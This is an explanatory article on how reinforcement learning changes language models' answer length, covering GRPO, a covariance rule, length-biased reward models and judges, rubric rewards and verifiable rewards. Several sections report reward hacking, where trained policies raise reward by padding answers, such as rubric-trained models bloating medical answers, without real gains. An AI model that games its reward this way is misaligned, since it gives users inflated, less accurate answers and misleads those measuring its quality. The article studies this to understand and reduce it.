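# Response length in reinforcement learning of language models: length bias, drift and reward exploitation

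## How reinforcement learning changes the length of a model's answers

Response length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model generates for one prompt, including any reasoning it writes out before the final answer. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Average response length often changes during this training, although nobody set it as a goal. Answers grew much longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. In other training runs, answers become shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues trained one vision-language model twice, changing only the loss function, and its answers lengthened in one run and shortened in the other.

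Growing length is sometimes a sign of improving reasoning, and researchers often interpret it that way. But longer answers take more compute to generate, and the extra text may contribute little to the solution. In *IAPO*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 mathematics problems to a small reasoning model and a PhD-level volunteer. Both solved all 20, but the model used an average of 1,658 words per problem, compared with the volunteer's 264.

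### Tokens, stopping and rewards

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. One of these tokens is a stop token, which ends the answer. Answer length therefore depends on the probability of stopping at each position, and small changes in that probability can have a large effect. A model with a 1% chance of stopping at every position writes 100 tokens on average, and one with a 0.5% chance writes 200. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis of length from this relationship. Where the model had a meaningful chance of stopping, a training update shortens answers if it raises the probability of the stop token and lengthens them if it raises the probability of another token.

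Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the stop token. So an update that makes a particular 900-token response more likely also slightly raises the probability that an answer will be 900 tokens long.

The scores come from either a learned reward or a verifiable reward, and neither is defined in terms of length. A learned reward is the output of a second model, either a reward model that developers have fitted to human or AI preferences or a general model acting as judge. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual way to build a reward model. People rank several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and developers break each ranking into pairs.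 They then fit a scoring function $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result, by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics or by running tests on code. Han and colleagues ran ten test cases per programming problem and gave a score of 1 only if all ten passed.

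### From rewards to updates

Policy-gradient methods turn these scores into changes of the network's parameters $\theta$. The training software samples a response $o$ to a prompt $q$, gives it a weight $W(o)$, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,W(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,\big],$$

which raises the probability of responses with large weights. In the original version, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, the weight is simply the reward. Most later methods put something less noisy in its place, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) compares a range of them as different choices of the one function $W$. The commonest choice is the advantage: how much better a response scored than a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes individual updates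 less erratic.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update by ignoring any further gain from a token once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. It usually takes its baseline from a value network, a second model, about the same size as the policy, that predicts the reward still to come.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in their experiments), each response $o_i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

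$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. A wrong turn in a correct solution earns as much credit as the decisive step, and so does the stop token at the end. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

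Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the response, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Clipping, which comes from PPO, limits the size of each step. The term $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Shao and colleagues made a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and, apart from the $\beta$ term, the update is a plain policy gradient in which each token has weight $A_i/|o_i|$. Dividing by length can itself change response length, and many later implementations, including the one Han and colleagues used, average over all tokens in the group instead.

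### Bias, drift and exploitation

Discussions of length easily run three things together.

A training set-up has a length bias when the reward, or the weight of a response in the loss, depends on length while quality stays fixed. For example, a reward model that reliably scores the longer of two equally good answers higher has a length bias, even if no one ever trains a policy on it.

Length drift occurs when average response length rises or falls during a training run, although no one specified the change as a goal. It can happen without length bias. If working through problems carefully solves more of them than guessing does, and takes more tokens, training with an unbiased checker will produce drift. Bias also doesn't always produce drift, since a reward that favours long answers and a loss that favours short ones can roughly cancel.

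Reward exploitation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. It need not involve length. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against only one of the two models. The two models' scores agreed early on, but at high reward the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other model did. This gap revealed exploitation that a length curve alone could not have shown.

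### The covariance rule

One small result connects rewards to length. Suppose that a prompt has a finite list of possible responses. Response $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and length $L_i$, and the update gives it weight $f_i$. Suppose also that training can raise or lower each $\pi_i$ freely, as long as they sum to one. A natural-gradient step, which measures its size by the change in the probabilities and not by the change in the parameters, then has a simple form. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives it: for a small step size $\eta$,

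$$\Delta\pi_i=\eta\,\pi_i\,(f_i-\bar f),\qquad \bar f=\sum_j \pi_j f_j .$$

Responses with above-average weight gain probability and the others lose it. Mean length is $\bar L=\sum_i\pi_iL_i$, so multiplying each change by $L_i$ and adding up gives

$$\Delta\bar L=\eta\sum_i \pi_i L_i(f_i-\bar f)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,f).$$

Mean length rises if longer responses tend to have larger weights, falls if they tend to have smaller ones, and does not change if length and weight are uncorrelated. Adding the same constant to every weight does not alter the effect on mean length.

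For right-or-wrong rewards the covariance has a closed form. Let $p$ be the success rate on the prompt. The rewards have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the standardised advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. The average advantage is zero, which means that the covariance is just the average of length times advantage. If the loss adds no weighting by length, this comes to

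$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,A)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

Han and colleagues derive the same expression, multiplied by the group size, in a different way. They count each ordinary token as a push against stopping and each stop token as a push towards it, weight each push by its advantage, and sum them over the group.

For example, a group of five responses has one right answer of 900 tokens and four wrong answers of 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens, which average 550. With $p=0.2$ the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer has advantage 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. The rule gives a covariance of $0.4\times(900-550)=140$. If these five are everything the policy can write, each with probability 0.2, a step of size 0.01 raises the probability of the right answer to 0.204 and lowers that of each wrong one to 0.199. Mean length rises from 620 to 621.4 tokens,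 a change of 0.01 times 140. If the right answer had been 300 tokens long, the covariance would have been −100 and the same rewards would have shortened the answers.

The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.3 when 10% or 90% are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Other things equal, prompts of medium difficulty therefore change length the most. GRPO also compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it can push length up even when wrong answers are longer on average across the batch. This can happen when right answers are longer than wrong ones on any given problem, but hard problems get longer attempts and more wrong answers.

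Han and colleagues conclude from their version of the formula that reward hacking through length does not occur. They reason that GRPO amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the policy's samples already have, so longer answers cannot raise the reward unless they are right more often. This seems right for a sound checker, a loss without length weighting and answers that all finish. Even then, the added tokens may not be useful, because GRPO reinforces length whenever right answers were longer, whatever the reason. They may have been longer because a checking step caught an error, or because a wordy habit happened to accompany good solutions. In the second case, length can rise with no gain in accuracy, which is drift and some waste, but not exploitation, because the measured reward has not risen either.

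### Where the rule stops holding

Real networks can't adjust each response freely. All responses to all prompts share the same parameters, so raising the probability of one changes many others. He and colleagues prove a version of the rule that allows for this. They use it to compare their own method with GRPO, but the algebra applies to any small step. Move the parameters by $\eta\,\Delta\theta$, and to first order the probability of each response grows in proportion to

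$$S(o)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\cdot\Delta\theta .$$

Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, mean length changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,S)$. $S$ equals the weight $f$ up to a constant in the idealised model, but in a real network it also depends on everything else in the batch. For example, training on hard mathematics problems might make the model less likely to stop in general, and so lengthen its replies to simple questions on which right and wrong answers were equally long.

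An example from Schwab shows how much the idealisation can hide, although it concerns success rates rather than length. If response probabilities can be adjusted freely and rewards are right-or-wrong, a natural-gradient step cannot lower the success rate to first order, even if the loss divides each response's weight by its length. But when Schwab tied the probabilities of a policy's three possible outcomes (a long failure, a short success and a long success) to a single parameter, the same kind of step made failure more likely.

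Tests of a related rule for entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are, also cast some doubt on the length rule. Under the entropy rule, entropy should change in proportion to the negative of the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives this for whole responses under the natural gradient. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared token-level versions of the rule with the entropy changes measured in training runs and found mostly weak rank correlations. The suggested explanation is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practitioners use other optimisers. The length rule relies on similar approximations, so it is better suited to working out whether a given factor makes responses longer or shorter than to predicting a length curve.

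A covariance between length and weight can arise in the reward, the loss formula or the generation cap. In the reward, a learned score may rise with length, or right answers may be longer than wrong ones. The choice of training questions can determine whether answers grow or shrink. Using the same model and algorithm, Liu and colleagues saw answers shorten on one dataset and lengthen once they added a set of harder mathematics problems. The loss formula can create a covariance even where the rewards have none, by multiplying each advantage by a factor that depends on length, as GRPO's $1/|o_i|$ does. The generation cap, the maximum number of tokens allowed in training, cuts off any response that reaches it, usually before the final answer. Such responses are the longest in their group and, as Han and colleagues note, almost always score zero, so the cap pushes length down even without a length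 penalty in the reward.

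## How learned rewards come to favour longer answers

Developers fit a reward model to choices between pairs of answers, and in most such datasets the longer answer is chosen more often. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards them. The initial imbalance is often small, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which gathers the published evidence, describes training against human preferences as greatly amplifying it.

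### Which answer people and AI judges pick

A simple way to measure the imbalance is to guess that the longer answer in each pair was preferred, and count how often the guess is right. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this for three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. The guess was right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and for 59.6% of pairs from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. It was right for 63.1% of pairs in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which no one had judged the answers. A language model wrote both answers in each RLCD pair, and the one it wrote under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the worse. Preference data can therefore favour longer answers even when no annotator prefers them.

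Many developers now use language models as judges, and some of these models favour longer answers more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that this preference was 11.3 points stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in human raters and 9.9 points stronger in Llama-3.3-70B, although it was slightly weaker in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. When the raters called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In these cases, the raters saw no overall difference in quality that could explain the judge's choice. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, the length bias was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people.

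Judges also favour longer answers when they rank or score several at once. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges assessed answers to medical questions. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 higher on a rubric, on average, even after controlling for the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list.

Longer answers often win for the good reason that they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a judge's preference into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass (the amount of information in the answer), which does. However, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, but that the extra length did not reliably go with better quality on the criteria that matter for patient safety.

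### How a 60/40 imbalance becomes a reward slope

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic function $\sigma$ to turn the difference between two answers' scores into a probability of preference. Training adjusts the scoring function $r$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ the other one. The loss uses nothing about the choice except its outcome. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting problem causal ambiguity: the label does not record which feature of the answer decided the choice, so the fit has to rely on patterns across many pairs.

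Length is one such pattern. Take 100 pairs, each with one answer of 300 tokens and one of 200, and suppose that annotators chose the longer answer in 60 of them. Let the reward depend on length alone, as $r=bL$. The average loss is then

$$-0.6\log\sigma(100b)-0.4\log\sigma(-100b).$$

At $b=0$, every pair contributes a gradient of the same size to the slope $b$. Of these, 60 increase the slope and 40 decrease it, so $b$ rises. It stops rising when $\sigma(100b)=0.6$, which means $100b=\ln 1.5\approx0.405$. Each extra token then adds about 0.004 to the reward.

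The fitted slope also applies to lengths outside the data. An 800-token answer would score about 2.03 points above a 300-token one, which corresponds to a predicted 88% preference for the longer answer. But no annotator in the example saw an 800-token answer, and many might have disliked it.

A real reward model can use many features besides length. If it could recognise whatever made the longer answers better, length would add little to its predictions. But correctness and relevance are hard to detect in a text, while length is easy to detect. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. When a model ranked a pair confidently and correctly, the preferred answer was mostly the longer one, and when it was confident but wrong, the preferred answer was mostly the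 shorter one.

Suppose a policy's answers to some prompt are all equally good and their lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. With $r=bL$, the covariance between length and reward is $b$ times the variance of length, or about $0.00405\times2{,}500\approx10$. Under the covariance rule, a step of size 0.01 then adds about 0.1 tokens to mean length. The change is small, but each further step also increases mean length as long as the answers still vary in length.

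GRPO can make the push much stronger. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so in this example $b$ cancels and an answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which it is longer than average. The covariance becomes 50, about five times as large. A reward model with a tenth of the bias would produce the same update on this prompt, because the answers do not differ in quality and only length separates their rewards.

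### Three datasets and a reward made only of length

In the founding study of this effect, Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model for each of three datasets and trained a policy against it with PPO, using Llama models of 7 billion parameters and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They also trained policies on a reward that ignored content. A panel of AI judges then chose between each trained policy's answers and those of the policy before training.

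| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of learned reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
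| Win rate of the longest of eight starting answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide gives an estimate of how much of the reward gain is not due to length. A rise in average reward within a bin must come from something other than length, while the rest of the gain comes from the policy writing longer answers. The estimate of 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few bins held answers from both before and after training. But the share not due to length was still only 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for drift, which kept answers much shorter. The Stack Exchange policy gained more within bins, perhaps because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

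One WebGPT prompt was a question about why adults do not roll out of bed. Before training, the policy answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it wrote seven sentences, including a remark that some people may choose to stay in one position.

The length-only reward was $1-|L/L^*-1|$, which is highest when an answer has the target length $L^*$ (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD). Training on it reproduced nearly all of the improvement that the learned rewards had brought. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judges may also favour long answers. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy did not help on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer on average (141 tokens) than those from the length-only run (118). So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest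 that the penalty for drift discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the target by adding description instead. Consistent with this, removing the penalty lowered win rates to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although it barely changed the Stack Exchange result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that longer answers are worthless, but stronger evidence that these reward models gave the policies little guidance beyond what a token count provides.

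Learned rewards do not always favour length. When Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to judgments of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training with it did not lengthen answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Some recent reward models also favour short answers, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for a preference for dense but wrong answers over wordy but correct ones.

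*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports weaker correlations, between 0.18 and 0.39, on dialogues that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Average length still rose in all three ordinary PPO runs, by 2%, 7% and 34%. The rise was largest where the correlation was weakest and smallest where it was strongest. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the correlation alone does not reliably predict how far length will drift. In the paper's summarisation experiments, policies trained without a penalty for drift wrote summaries about four times as long as those trained with one, and the longer summaries won only 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

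### Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

A more recent form of learned reward replaces the single overall score with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total. A rubric seems to leave less room than a single score for a hidden bias toward length, since none of its criteria need to mention length.

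Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on medical and scientific questions. During the medical training, average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They sorted the rubric items by type and found that items rewarding an answer for containing something, such as a list of at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items requiring the absence of something, such as false statements or invented eligibility criteria, carried 8.6%.

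Adding text to an answer can satisfy a "contains" item that the answer had missed, and it rarely undoes one that is already satisfied. It can also break a "does not contain" item, but those items carry far less weight. If an extra paragraph gains, on average, a fraction $p$ of the weight on "contains" items and loses a fraction $q$ of the weight on "does not contain" items, it raises the reward whenever $90.2\,p>8.6\,q$, which holds unless $q$ is more than about ten times $p$.

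The measurements fit this account. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training, so that differences in prompt difficulty could not distort the result. The share of "contains" items that an answer met had a correlation of 0.525 with its length, compared with −0.005 for "does not contain" items. The second figure averages over weak, opposite correlations of −0.087 for prohibitions on particular content and 0.068 for requirements that everything stated be correct. By the end of training, the policy met 42.5% of the "contains" items by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the "does not contain" items fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

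Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the fact that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it might become bloated, tangential or subtly false. Rubrics written by experts show a milder form of the same imbalance. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote, "contains" items account for 76.1% of the weight.

Other AI judges did not find the longer answers better overall. Three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate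 answer, which tilted the comparison somewhat. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between rubric items and length only as a correlation. Training the same policy on rubrics with a different balance of items would test this link more directly.

### The same model trained with a verifier and with a reward model

Comparisons between learned and verifiable rewards usually involve different prompts too, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the length. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, varied the reward and the prompts separately. Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same PPO recipe. Some runs used a verifier that checked the final answer, and others used a reward model. They measured the length of the trained models' answers to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended instructions.

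| Training | Median tokens on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| None | 668 |
| Verifier, mathematics or multi-subject questions | 434–440 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 400 |
| Reward model, multi-subject questions | 528 |
| Reward model, half mathematics and half chat | 665 |
| Reward model, chat | 729 |

Answers grew longer under the reward model only as the training prompts became more open-ended. After training on mathematics prompts, the policy trained with the reward model wrote slightly shorter AlpacaEval answers than the one trained with the verifier. Open-ended prompts probably had this effect because a request for travel advice always leaves room for another suggestion, while extra text adds little to a finished solution of a competition problem. On mathematics problems, answer length stayed between 433 and 557 tokens for every trained policy, near the base model's 466.

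Base models often fail to stop, which also complicates comparisons of answer length before and after training. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended requests, 25.6% of the base model's answers reached the 4,096-token limit. These raised its mean length to 1,444 tokens, while its median was 613. Training on chat prompts with the reward model lowered the mean to 1,062 but raised the median to 970.

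The longer answers from chat training seem to have been better. On AlpacaEval, a judge model preferred them to reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo 68.8% of the time, and 61.2% after a statistical correction for length. The policy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 30.8% and 29.9%, so length accounts for some of the difference between the two policies, but not most of it. On Arena-Hard, correcting for both length and formatting did not change the order of the policies. Another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained policy first. These corrections cannot rule out that the reward model and the judges share some other superficial bias.

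### Legitimate length and bias

Some requests call for a long answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request for a simple explanation, where they expect users to want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer is enough. A good reward would rise with length for the first but not for the second. But the ordinary reward model they fitted to WebGPT misranked 19% of the pairs where annotators had preferred the longer answer and 64% of the others, the latter being worse than guessing.

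When Bu and colleagues tried existing methods that suppress the effect of length on every prompt, the reward model's scores matched annotators' choices less often overall. They take this as a sign that the methods remove a legitimate preference along with the bias. But if annotators chose some long answers out of habit or because the answers looked thorough, removing only the bias would also reduce agreement, so the drop does not show that the methods removed a legitimate preference.

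The difficulty is built into the Bradley–Terry model. Write the reward as $r=q+bL$, where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $b$ the bias towards length. For any number $c$,

$$q+bL=(q+cL)+(b-c)L.$$

Both sides give every answer the same reward, so they give the same probability of each choice for every pair. On the left, annotators overrate length by $b$ per token, while on the right, longer answers really are better by $c$ per token and the bias is only $b-c$. We cannot tell which description is correct from preference labels, however many we collect. We would need an independent measure of quality, or an experiment that changes length while holding quality fixed.

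*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) came close to such an experiment with 51 practising lawyers. A language model wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers preferred the response of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. However, intended quality was strongly correlated with length. Yang and colleagues then regenerated the weaker responses to make them longer than the stronger ones, and lawyers from the original study made 300 further comparisons. About 66% of the original advantage over chance, or some 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better response as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues decline to call the result a bias, because good legal work often needs space for edge cases and careful distinctions. Lengthening the weaker responses may also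 have improved them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to keep the content fixed by having a language model rewrite answers in a wordier style. Reward models and AI judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The researchers did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. This is good evidence that reward models overvalue superficial features, but an average over five features is weaker evidence about length in particular. The rewriting also sometimes changed the content. One sample answer states in a single line that regular exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. Its wordier version also recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day and mentions lower levels of cortisol,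 a hormone linked to stress. Some readers would reasonably count these additions as an improvement.

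## How right-or-wrong rewards become tied to length without mentioning it

A program that checks a final answer against the known one gives a correct response the same score whether it is 50 tokens long or 5,000. Training on that score can still change length, because a policy's right and wrong responses often differ in length. If the loss isn't weighted by length, the covariance rule gives the pressure on length for each prompt as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})$, where $p$ is the probability of a right response, so the direction depends only on which average length is larger.

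### The same gap within a problem and across problems

Measuring this gap by pooling answers to many problems can give the wrong sign. Suppose a policy answers one easy problem and one hard problem ten times each.

| | Right answers | Their mean length | Wrong answers | Their mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 8 | 320 | 2 | 220 |
| Hard problem | 2 | 1,000 | 8 | 900 |
| Both together | 10 | 456 | 10 | 764 |

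On each problem, right answers are 100 tokens longer than wrong ones, but in the pooled data they are 308 tokens shorter because most of them come from the easy problem, where every answer is short. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes as a relationship between two variables that reverses when the population is split into subgroups.

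GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so the pooled gap has no direct effect. In the example, the covariance is $0.4\times100=40$ on both problems, and training lengthens the answers to both.

Many published findings about length and correctness combine results across questions. Across six mathematics benchmarks, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong, even when they finished well below the token limit. This could be because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model averaged 318 tokens on easy geometry problems and solved 72.7% of them, but averaged 412 tokens on hard ones and solved 5.5%. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) raises the possibility that the extra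 length itself introduces errors and makes a question look harder than it is. Neither explanation is enough to predict whether training would make answers longer or shorter.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured both relationships in Llama 3.2 3B. They generated 1,000 stretches of reasoning for each of 100 problems and correlated their length with each of two rewards, first over the pooled data and then within each problem. The first reward was the probability the model assigned to the reference answer after its reasoning, which on average equals a right-or-wrong reward. The second was the logarithm of that probability.

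| Problems and reward | Pooled correlation | Average within-problem correlation | Mean reasoning tokens before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, probability | slightly negative | slightly positive | 327 → 314 |
| MATH, log-probability | negative | negative | 327 → 299 |
| Proofs, log-probability | slightly positive | clearly negative | 474 → 9 |

The difference between the pooled and within-problem correlations is clearest in the proofs. The reasoning almost disappeared, as the within-problem correlation implied, whereas the pooled correlation would have suggested little change or slight growth. Before training, the reference answer was more probable directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning, so shorter reasoning earned a higher reward.

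### Hard problems and longer answers

Some problems take several steps, and a policy that usually jumps to an answer will get them right mainly when it happens to work through those steps. Its correct responses are then longer than its incorrect ones, so rewarding correctness also makes responses longer.

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on different parts of Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. A problem counted as easy if the model solved it in at least six of eight attempts, and as hard if it solved it in at most two. Training on hard problems alone made answers much longer, while training on easy ones made them shorter. The table shows each trained model's accuracy as a percentage.

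| Training problems | All test problems | Easy test problems | Medium test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| Easy | 43.3 | 76.3 | 41.5 | 10.9 |
| Medium | 45.4 | 79.5 | 44.4 | 11.9 |
| Hard | 42.8 | 68.2 | 45.7 | 15.1 |

Training on hard problems nearly tripled accuracy on hard test problems and reduced it on easy ones. This could be because longer reasoning helps only on problems that need it, or because the model had practiced on similar problems. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for being longer or for being shorter. Length changed a great deal but accuracy changed only a little, so the longer answers were probably not the main source of the gains. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lengthening mostly to GRPO's division by response length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.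 Because hard problems produce many wrong answers, training on them strengthens this effect. The experiment with hard problems is good evidence that difficulty affects length, but weaker evidence that the reward alone caused the lengthening.

Longer reasoning is not always more accurate on hard problems, either. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 answers per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. They subtracted each question's average to remove differences in difficulty. For most models, the shorter attempts at a question were more often right. In mathematics, this was clearest on the harder questions. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer reasoning.

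This is probably because these models already reason at great length, so an unusually long attempt at a hard problem has often run into dead ends. Feng and colleagues cut failed lines of reasoning out of wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and had the model continue from there. Removing the first failed line raised the success rate from 21% to 29%, and removing the last raised it from 10% to 24%. Training on hard problems may therefore lengthen answers if the model reasons too briefly, but shorten them if it already reasons at length. Feng and colleagues did not train any models, so this remains a prediction.

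Growth can also spread to problems that have no length gap. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, followed problems that a model solved on every attempt before training. The advantages for such answers are all zero, so they give GRPO no direct signal to change them. The answers still grew longer during training, including on test problems. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a new stretch of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard problems, especially the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that habits learned on hard problems carry over to easy ones because the same parameters produce both. Supervised training of the same base model also lengthened these answers, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause.

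### Easy problems as a brake

On an easy problem, a wrong answer often makes a mistake early and continues at length. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right and the wrong one is 4,000 tokens longer than the rest. The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is only about 0.24, but the length difference is large enough to make the covariance about −970. If half the answers to a harder problem are right, and the right ones are 1,000 tokens longer, the covariance is +500. One long wrong answer on an easy problem can therefore outweigh a substantial push toward longer answers from a harder one.

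Developers often discard easy problems because they provide little training signal. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) removed only the problems that the model solved on all 16 attempts, and gave moderately easy ones extra weight. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and capped responses at 16,384 tokens. Over 1,050 updates, answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from about 33% to about 70%.

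Much of this rise seems to have come from more answers finishing within the limit, since truncated answers count as wrong. When Bounhar and colleagues allowed about 42,000 tokens, the original model was the most accurate on AIME25. The table also covers a second stage of training, on harder problems.

| | Original model | After the stage with easy problems | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
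| AIME25 accuracy | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Mean tokens on AIME25 | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| Mean tokens over six benchmarks | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |

The training halved the length of answers. The model solved four fewer of the 30 AIME25 problems after the first stage, but the second stage recovered three of those four.

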